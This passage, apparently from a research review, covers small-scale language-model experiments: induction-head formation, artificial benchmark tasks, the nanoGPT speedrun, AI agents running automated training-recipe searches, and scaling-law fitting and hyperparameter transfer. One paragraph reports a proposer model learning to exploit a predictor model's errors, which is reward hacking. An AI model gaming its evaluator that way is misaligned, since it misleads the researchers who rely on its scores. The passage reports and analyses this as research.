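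Promoting the structure lowered the loss early in training but made the final model much worse. Suppressing it caused a separate sudden drop in the loss at around step 6,000, which suggests that the model was learning another useful strategy that normally competes with the structure. The team therefore tried suppressing the structure only briefly. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When the team stopped suppressing it during the drop at around step 6,000, the models ended up worse on every measure. After much longer suppression, the structure never rose abruptly.

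The improvement in loss from 1.77 to 1.75 is less convincing. The team chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss of the stopping times they tried, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

### Supplying part of a circuit in advance

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues gave a network finished parts of a circuit from the start of training. This method can supply any step of induction, whereas Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys made one step easier.

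Each training example contained two images of handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, followed by a third image that matched one of the first two. A network with two attention layers had to give the matching label. At first it divided its guesses between the two labels, and then it suddenly learned to choose the right one.

Disabling heads one at a time in the finished network misleadingly made all eight second-layer heads look unimportant. Removing any one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, but the strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven without it. When the team trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, all of them learned the task, though more slowly.

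To find out why learning was sudden, the team used clamping, which holds chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. The idea comes from a toy model whose output is the product of three learned quantities. If the correct output is 1,

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-(1-abc)\,bc$$

When $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, the slope for $a$ is only about −0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, it is −0.9. Each quantity rises quickly when the other two are already high, but when all three start low, they barely change at first and then rise together.

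| Parts supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | nearly smooth |
| Previous-token step and matching | smooth |

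Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label. Earlier work had largely taken the third for granted. More characters slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. This suggests that a language model with a larger vocabulary might form induction heads later, but nobody has shown that the same three parts determine when the heads form in natural text.

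### Experiments on artificial tasks

Singh and colleagues could isolate these parts because they had designed a task that requires induction. Allen-Zhu (2025), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, argues that researchers should compare architectures on such tasks too, because small experiments on natural text are too noisy. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, chance can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while a useful new design may add only 2. These models also fail simple two-step questions. For example, told that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, they can't answer when Bob was born. If the models are all guessing, researchers can't tell from equal scores which design would learn the skill better.

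Allen-Zhu designed five tasks that provide unlimited training examples of one skill each:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Depo | follow a chain of links whose order has been scrambled |
| Brevo | list everything that an item depends on |
| Capo | remember invented biographies after 100 exposures to each |
| Mano | work out nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 |
| Lano | produce strings that obey an invented grammar |

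The differences can be large. In one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero on chains of four links, while one with Canon layers scored over 50% on chains of eight. Chance still affects the results, and on Mano smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even with two seeds and four learning rates. But a run takes only about 10 to 128 GPU-hours, compared with 7,000 to 40,000 for the larger natural-text runs, so researchers can repeat the experiment across many model sizes and task difficulties.

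Success on artificial tasks may not carry over to real data. Natural text mixes many skills and may contain few examples of the hard ones, so a design that learns long chains quickly may have little advantage there. The choice of tasks also affects which design does better. Before Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet did better than the transformer on Brevo but worse on Depo.

The later runs on natural text partly address this worry. The advantage of Canon layers, which did not show after 100 billion tokens, was clear after a trillion tokens of better text. The artificial tasks had also suggested that linear models are worse than transformers at retrieving information from their input, but standard benchmarks did not show this. At 8 billion parameters and the same learning rate, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers averaged 67.9 on the benchmarks, and the corresponding transformer averaged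 67.1. When Allen-Zhu mixed five people's birth years into 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of the years, Gated DeltaNet was right 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%.

Another prediction, that transformers learn multi-step reasoning faster than linear models, remains untested on natural text. Even at 8 billion parameters, no model reliably beat guessing on the two-step birth-year question. Allen-Zhu sees this as a failure of natural-text experiments and recommends including reasoning examples early in training. A sceptic could reply that a difference nobody can detect after a trillion tokens matters little for how to train such models today.

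The same researcher designed the tasks, the layers and the follow-up, so an independent test would be valuable. Canon layers helped larger transformers less than small ones. They let small transformers follow chains two to four times as long, but raised the larger ones' benchmark average by only 0.8 to 1.5 points.

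## Speed benchmarks and automated experiment loops

One way to improve a training recipe is to try many changes on the same small model and keep the ones that help. Volunteers have done this in a public contest since 2024, and AI agents now run the same kind of search by themselves.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan (2024) describes in *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors to train a language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on validation text, which is kept out of training. They may not alter the text, which comes from a collection of web pages called FineWeb, but they may change almost everything else, including the architecture and the batch size. The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and took him 45 minutes to train.

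The final loss varies with the random seed, so contestants claiming a record must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Together these records cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6 (the factors multiply). Some records use the hardware better, and others need fewer tokens. By early 2025 the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the original.

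The best-known invention is the Muon optimiser. The update to a weight matrix has a singular value decomposition $G=USV^\top$, and usually a few of the singular values in $S$ are much larger than the rest. Muon applies approximately $UV^\top$ instead, so the weights move about equally far in every direction. Jordan reports that Muon made training about 1.5 times as data-efficient and added less than 2% to the running time.

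A separate optimiser track counts training steps instead of minutes. The data and architecture are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimiser, the initial weights and settings such as the learning-rate schedule.

### One setting for the whole model

A speed contest at one model size rewards settings that suit only that size. In *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the user chooses only the depth (the number of layers), and the training code calculates the width, number of attention heads, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. A 12-layer model trains in about five minutes on eight processors, and one with 24 to 26 layers matches the largest GPT-2. Karpathy accepts a change only if it works at every depth.

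nanochat has its own leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2 on a set of benchmark tasks. OpenAI's original run took 168 hours in 2019. Between late January and early March 2026 the record fell from 3.04 to 2.02 hours, and most of that came from switching to a different training dataset, which the speedrun's rules forbid.

### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Karpathy handed the search to an AI agent. The loop in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has four steps:

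1. The agent edits the file that contains the model, the optimiser and the training procedure.
2. The edited code trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor.
3. The agent reads the validation loss in bits per byte of text, which makes models with different vocabularies comparable.
4. If the loss has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

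A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent may not edit the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that an agent Karpathy left running for two days carried out about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model, which trained 11% faster. Critics replied that companies have long used similar automated searches, called AutoML. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker, because an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments.

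### How useless changes pass the test

Chance alone could produce a list of 20 improvements. Suppose that all 700 changes were useless, that the researcher knew the baseline's average loss exactly, and that single runs scatter around it in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A useless change beats the average by more than $2\sigma$ in 2.28% of cases, so the expected number that pass is

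$$700\times0.0228\approx16$$

These 16 would also look impressive, with an average apparent gain of about $2.4\sigma$.

A loop that compares each new score with the best so far would keep only about six of 700 useless changes, because each lucky score raises the score that later changes must beat. But by the end, that score would be about $3.1\sigma$ better than the recipe really is, and a change with a true benefit of $1\sigma$ would have only about a 2% chance of passing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies such problems in loops that rewrite a model's instructions. Its follow-up experiments start from an instruction fixed in advance, because one chosen for its high score would probably do worse on a retest and make later gains look too small.

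The remedy is to retest the changes that passed the first test, using new seeds and ignoring their first scores. In the invented example below, 20 of the 700 changes really lower the loss by $2\sigma$. Each change that passes the first test gets four new runs, and their average must beat the baseline by $1\sigma$, again two standard errors.

| Stage | Training runs | Useless changes left | Real improvements left |
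|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | – | 680 | 20 |
| One run each | 700 | 15 | 10 |
| Four fresh runs each | about 100 | 0.4 | 9.8 |

Most of the changes kept after the first stage are useless. The second stage removes nearly all of them using a seventh of the compute, but it cannot recover the ten real improvements that the first stage rejected by chance.

Testing on a larger model also introduces new, independent random variation, and it filters out changes that help only at the original size. Karpathy's 11% improvement is therefore much better evidence than the list of 20 changes. But he applied the changes together, so the result shows only that they helped overall, and a few could easily be useless or harmful.

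Selection causes a similar problem when predictions replace training runs. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better recipes. They estimated that running every proposal would cost over $16 million, so they used a second language model to predict the gains from records of real experiments. The proposer gradually learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated, and when the set of records was fixed, the predictor's rankings became worse than random. They largely prevented this by regularly running the proposals with the highest predictions and adding the results to the records. Even then, 39% of the final proposals for standard language models made the models worse in real training, down from 70% before the proposer was trained.

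### What a five-minute budget favours

Fresh seeds cannot correct a bias that every run shares. Karpathy notes that autoresearch finds the best model for its own time budget and hardware. Suppose that, after $t$ five-minute periods, two recipes have these losses:

$$L_A=3.10+\frac{0.5}{\sqrt t},\qquad L_B=3.00+\frac{0.8}{\sqrt t}$$

After five minutes, recipe A is ahead by 0.20, and repeating the five-minute runs would not change that. The curves cross after 45 minutes, and after about eight hours B is ahead by 0.07. Real recipes can behave similarly. In He and colleagues' experiment, a higher readout learning rate gave a very large early advantage that had almost disappeared by the end.

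Time limits also favour small models and training steps that need little compute. The *NanoGPT Slowrun* contest instead limits contestants to 100 million tokens and lets them train for as long as they like. This makes large models with heavy regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising) and slow, compute-heavy optimisers attractive, though an agent with five minutes per run would probably reject both.

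### Comparing AI models as experimenters

Agents have improved quickly at this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that agents struggled to reproduce 19 known speedrun records, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. METR judged that none of them involved a deep idea, but one of the agents found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

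The AI company Prime Intellect has run two large experiments on the optimiser track. In the first, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs and got down to 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. They relied heavily on other contestants' public submissions. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also tended to accumulate changes. Removing components one at a time and retuning the rest improved the better agent's record by about 20 steps, because some components had been making the results worse.

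The second experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), made 153 autonomous runs with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then reached 2,600. A recipe that needs $s$ steps closes this share of the gap:

$$\frac{3290-s}{3290-2600}$$

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose the margin below 3.28 so that luck alone would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results:

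| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |

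The other models that set a valid record closed between 7% and 26% of the gap.

The large differences are probably real, but the exact order is less certain. Fable 5 had three times as much time as Opus 5, and after 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of 54 steps between two runs of the same model. For most models, the company started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. Picking the best of three would improve a model's 24-hour result by about 40 steps on average, and a model with more attempts would gain more.

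Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but the best ones handled noise better. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after testing one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger ones tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when a record seemed likely. After adopting a change, they retested the older ones and removed any that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

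In 42 runs, the agents found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models switched to comparing recipes on a shared seed.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness on a different problem. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain.

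### Choosing recipes by a different loss

The speedrun's target, loss on web text, may not suit every purpose. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from random weights to fix software bugs, using 1.76 million recorded sessions of coding agents. He chose the recipe by the loss on 495 held-out sessions, counting only the commands and edits the agent had written. In his earlier work, loss on whole sessions had ranked models in the wrong order because it included the terminal's output.

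Chai then compared the chosen recipe with a standard one at four sizes. The test was 91 of the easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The smallest and largest models, and one in between, solved:

| Parameters (excluding vocabulary) | Standard recipe | Chosen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million | 0 | 3 |
| about 340 million | 15 | 23 |
| about 905 million | 25 | 34 |

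The advantage held over a 40-fold range of model sizes and on a measure that was not used to select the recipe. Each model had one attempt per task, so none of the three differences is convincing alone, but the same recipe did better at all four sizes. The two recipes differ in architecture, tokeniser and smaller details, and the comparison cannot show whether selecting by loss on web text would have led to a worse recipe.

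### Tests at much larger sizes

Jordan tested the speedrun's recipe of 18 October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size used in the contest. The model matched GPT-2 on a common-sense benchmark for $233 instead of $576, making it 2.5 times cheaper. At 124 million parameters, the two records dated that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the baseline. Cost and speed are different measures, but the benefit may well have been smaller in the larger model. Jordan also expects some of the tricks not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

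Muon has been used at a much larger scale, to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Their developers evidently found it worth using, but this does not show that the gain is as large as in the contest, and optimiser gains often shrink as models grow.

Karpathy's plan is for groups of agents to tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. If compute quadruples whenever model size doubles, promoting a quarter of the ideas each time keeps the compute per round constant. Starting with 700 ideas, researchers would have about three left after four promotions, at 16 times the original model size, and the five rounds together would use five times the compute of the first. This process removes ideas that stop working as models grow, but it also removes ideas that help only in larger models. That could be a serious loss, because the biggest efficiency gains have come from innovations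 whose benefits grow with scale, according to a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that METR cites.

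## Predicting loss and settings at larger scale

Testing an idea at one model size before trying it at the next requires training runs at every size. Researchers can skip some of these runs by using a scaling law. They train several small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to predict the loss at the size they plan to build. They also need to choose hyperparameters before the large run, because it is too expensive to repeat until the settings are right.

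### The formula and a worked prediction

The most widely used scaling law gives the loss of a model with $p$ parameters trained on $d$ tokens:

$$L(p,d)=E+\frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B}{d^{b}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can know exactly how a writer will continue a sentence. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink. If $a$ is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the second term.

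The best-known constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), who fitted the law to over 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected them. With the corrected constants, the prediction for Hoffmann and colleagues' own large model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is

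$$1.8172+\frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}}\approx1.8172+0.0815+0.0752=1.9739$$

Training compute is about $6pd$, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. These three models would all take as much compute as Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
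| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The best division is the one where moving a little compute from parameters to data, or back, gains nothing:

$$a\,\frac{A}{p^{a}}=b\,\frac{B}{d^{b}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p\propto c^{\,b/(a+b)}$$

Here $c$ is compute. The exponent is 0.51 with the corrected constants, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

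### Fitting the curve

Fitting the law means finding the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses using the Huber penalty, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit. Because a search for the best constants can get stuck on a poor answer, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

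The search still stopped too early, because the original code averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers too small. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 losses from the colours of the dots in a published figure. After leaving out five outliers, they got quite different constants. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with two other methods they had used. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs.

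The published paper also rounded $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss from limited data by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The recommendation is more reliable than these errors suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* still found a ratio of about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that inconsistencies of up to 15.2% in the models' parameter counts hardly affect it.

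### Why two scaling laws disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute $c$ as $c^{0.88}$. Their law implies that a developer with a hundred times as much compute should train a model 58 times as large on only 1.7 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' law implies that model size and text should each grow tenfold. The earlier advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

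Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier team had not matched the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting its methods step by step. They used models with 5 to 901 million parameters and over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed like this:

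| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The suspected cause made little difference. The result in the last row was obtained without lowering the learning rate during training and still agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues, though lowering it does improve the loss.

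The real causes all affect small models more than large ones. Leaving out the output layer underestimates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The original warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is longer than the entire best run for some small models. Each training step also used about half a million tokens, so a small model took only a few hundred steps. Errors like these change the slope of the fitted line, which makes predictions less accurate the further the line is extended.

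Porian and colleagues chose their settings using runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the ratio they ended up with. They estimate that perfect tuning at every ratio would make little difference, and the settings worked about as well on a second dataset that they had not used for tuning.

### Forecasting a frontier model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made for a model that was at the frontier at the time. OpenAI fitted the curve

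$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here $C$ is compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the irreducible loss. The company made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its results, and the final loss landed very close to the curve. The test text was OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data.

This success depends on the constant $c$. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refitted the published points with and without it. A plain power law, which predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows, had an exponent of 0.067 and an $R^2$ of 0.96. Adding an irreducible loss of 0.92 bits per word raised the exponent to 0.120 and $R^2$ to 0.9999. Ten times as much compute lowers the whole loss by 14% on the first curve, and lowers the part above 0.92 by 24% on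 the second.

OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably across sizes, and most scaling laws predict less accurately than OpenAI's did. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 models that others had trained, using the smaller models in a family to predict the loss of the largest. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4% of the loss, and repeated training runs of the same model can differ by nearly as much.

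A 4% error in predicting Chinchilla's loss is 0.08, about half of all the loss that more parameters and data could remove. It is also four times the difference between the best and worst rows in the table of compute budgets. A comparison of two options can be more accurate than either forecast, because errors common to both cancel out.

Choshen and colleagues found that adding intermediate checkpoints to the fit, which requires no extra training, greatly improved it as long as they left out the first 10% of training. Larger models gave better predictions than small ones when everything else was equal, but several small models could be more useful than one large one because a single unlucky run distorts the curve. A developer who has already started the large run can usually predict its final loss about a third of the way through.

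### Carrying settings to a larger model

A loss forecast assumes that the large model will train as well as the small ones did, which requires good settings. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width (the length of the vectors inside it). In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trace this to how changes in the weights add up.

When a neuron sums $n$ inputs using random initial weights, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the sum grows only as $\sqrt n$. But a training step changes the weights in ways that push the output in the same direction, so the change in the sum grows as $n$. The Adam optimiser moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, so at the same learning rate, a layer 16 times as wide changes its output about 16 times as much per step.

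A lower learning rate for the whole network would prevent this, but then the embeddings, whose updates do not grow with width, would barely learn. The maximal update parametrisation rescales each kind of weight separately, so that every layer changes by a similar amount at any width:

| Weights | Initial variance | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | independent of $n$ | independent of $n$ |
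| Hidden layers | $1/n$, as usual | proportional to $1/n$ instead of constant |
| Output layer | $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ instead of constant |

Attention scores are divided by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$ because training aligns queries with keys. An engineer can then tune a narrow proxy model and copy its settings to the target model.

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model with a width of 256 and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model's final loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they trained with GPT-3's original settings. However, the comparison model used a different method of encoding token positions by mistake, and they trained it in 16-bit arithmetic but used 32-bit for the model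 with the copied settings after numerical problems. The test shows that settings found at 40 million parameters can work well for a model 168 times as large, but these differences make it unclear how much of the 0.05 reduction in loss came from the settings.

Their experiment on German-to-English translation is smaller and cleaner. With the same compute, they could try 64 settings on a 4-million-parameter proxy or five on the 40-million-parameter target. Over 25 repetitions of the search, settings chosen on the proxy gave slightly better median translation quality and avoided the worst outcomes. When they copied settings without the rescaling, training failed.

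Weight decay and other settings that prevent overfitting do not carry over with this method, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the width. Transfer to deeper networks has experimental support but no theory behind it, and the best spread of initial weights did not carry over well to greater depth.

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and fit a curve to the best settings themselves. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this for each sensitive setting $h$, using

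$$h(p,d)=h_0+k\,p^{-u}d^{-v}$$

They found the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, using models of up to about 500 million parameters, and fitted the four constants to these results. To check the fit, they ran a full search for the standard AdamW optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found in the search.

*Resolving Discrepancies* did the same for learning rate and batch size, using models of 5 to 108 million parameters. A 901-million-parameter model trained once with the predicted settings reached a loss of 2.943, which fit the trend from the smaller models. This worked only after the team adjusted how long Adam averages past gradients, because gradients from small batches are noisy and need more averaging. DeepSeek had found a very similar rule for batch size, but its learning rates differed by a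 factor of two to three. A curve for the best setting therefore depends on the rest of the training setup, and a developer who borrows one should check it.

### How much tuning a small-scale law needs

Many researchers have concluded that scaling laws are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues argue that the models in those studies were badly tuned. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. For every run they drew the learning rate, batch size and five other settings at random from wide ranges. They then varied how many of these configurations they used at each size:

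| Configurations per size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | a clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | an accurate law |

A scaling law describes the best loss attainable at each size, and a short search does not find that loss. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so four random tries have a 28% chance of including one of them. At 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1% and the chance is 73%. Even 0.1 is a coarse standard, because the team's best law had a typical error of about 0.004 at 268 million parameters.

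Larger models are also easier to tune because fewer settings matter. The team estimated an effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, which counts the independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss. It fell to one as models grew. If chance differences between runs are ignored, the gap between the best of $M$ random configurations and the true optimum shrinks as

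$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

They calculate that a result requiring 100 runs when $\gamma$ is 2 would require 14 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 858 when $\gamma$ is 3.

Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%, but the law was still recognisable without this step. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, although in *Resolving Discrepancies* the choice of method strongly affected the recommended model size.

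The figure of 256 depends on the range searched, which here covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. An engineer who already knows roughly where good settings lie would need fewer tries.

### Rankings that rest on the irreducible loss

An accurate law at 268 million parameters may still be useless at 100 billion. As a model grows, the terms for size and data shrink towards zero and the prediction approaches $E$. Someone who compares two designs far beyond the data is therefore mostly comparing two estimates of $E$, and small models are too far from that limit to reveal it. In this invented example, the curves are $1.8+2.2x^{-0.15}$ and $1.6+2.4x^{-0.133}$, where $x$ is compute relative to the smallest model:

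| Relative compute | Curve with $E=1.8$ | Curve with $E=1.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 3.37 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.08 | 1.98 |

If the measurements stop at 100, a little noise is enough to hide the difference between the curves, even though the curves differ by 0.10 at a million. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of $E$ varied greatly.

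The effect of an error on the prediction also depends on the model size at which it occurs. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithms of the losses at four evenly spaced sizes and predicts the next size up. An error at the largest size shifts the prediction by its full amount, an error at the smallest or third size shifts it by half that error's amount, and an error at the second has no effect. The team therefore recommends doing many runs at the smallest size, where each takes little compute, but using most of the total compute at the largest.

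They tested their approach on the old question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in range. The original design, post-norm, normalises after adding a layer's output to the residual stream. Pre-norm, now standard, normalises the input to each layer instead. They tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried the same number of post-norm configurations at 134 million, but about four times as many at 4 and 34 million because post-norm was harder to tune.

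Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the measured range. Beyond that range, post-norm was predicted to eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but if both shared one value, pre-norm was predicted to stay ahead, with an advantage that grew with compute. The two versions predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the data were not enough to choose between them.

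If $E$ reflects the unpredictability of the text, it can reasonably be expected to be the same for any two designs trained on the same text. But a fitted $E$ also includes loss caused by a design's limits or by poor tuning, which can differ between designs. Lourie and colleagues prefer pre-norm for reasons beyond $E$. Its good settings became much more common as models grew, while many post-norm configurations remained stuck at a worse loss. The two designs also scored about the same on benchmarks at equal loss, so a lower loss was worth having.

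Their conclusion matches the one the field reached years ago, which is encouraging, but they knew that answer when they chose how to weigh the evidence. An unsettled question would be a harder test. The method also applies only while the training text stays fixed, because changing the text can break the link between loss and ability.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small ones

Researchers first noticed some training problems in models that were too expensive to study. In one problem, attention scores grow so large that each head puts all its weight on a single token, and training fails. Dehghani and colleagues saw this in a 22-billion-parameter image model. In another, the scores that a language model converts into output probabilities drift to very negative values.

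Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, produced both failures in small models by raising the learning rate. The second appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The approach works because attention scores start to grow out of control at lower learning rates in larger models, so a small model at a high rate can fail in the same way as a large one at an ordinary rate.

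The remedies engineers had used in large models also worked here. Normalising queries and keys before comparing them stops attention scores from growing too large, and allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate of 0.3. A small penalty on $(\log Z)^2$, where $Z$ is the softmax denominator, is enough to control the output scores.

The team also used small models to predict a failure. They measured how the largest attention scores grew with model size and extended the trend to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, which it did when they trained it. From another trend, they found a less obvious problem: gradients shrink as models grow, until the tiny constant that AdamW adds to prevent division by zero is no longer negligible and makes the updates too small. Their experiments cover runs that diverge slowly, and sudden spikes in the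 loss may have other causes.

To measure how much the learning rate matters, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the damage over rates $\eta$ from 0.0003 to 0.3:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\operatorname{mean}_{\eta}\left[\min(\ell(\eta),\ell_0)-\ell^*\right]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss, $\ell_0$ the loss before training and $\ell^*$ the best final loss. By this measure, larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, even with normalised queries and keys. Lourie and colleagues found the opposite using a different measure. Their search included much lower learning rates, and they trained larger models on more text. Wortsman and colleagues trained every size for the same number of steps and included very high rates, where large models fail first. Both findings could be right, because a large model may have more settings that work well and also fail sooner when the learning rate is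 too high. The maximal update parametrisation kept the best learning rate steady in Wortsman and colleagues' tests but did not reduce this sensitivity.

### Optimisers that lose their lead

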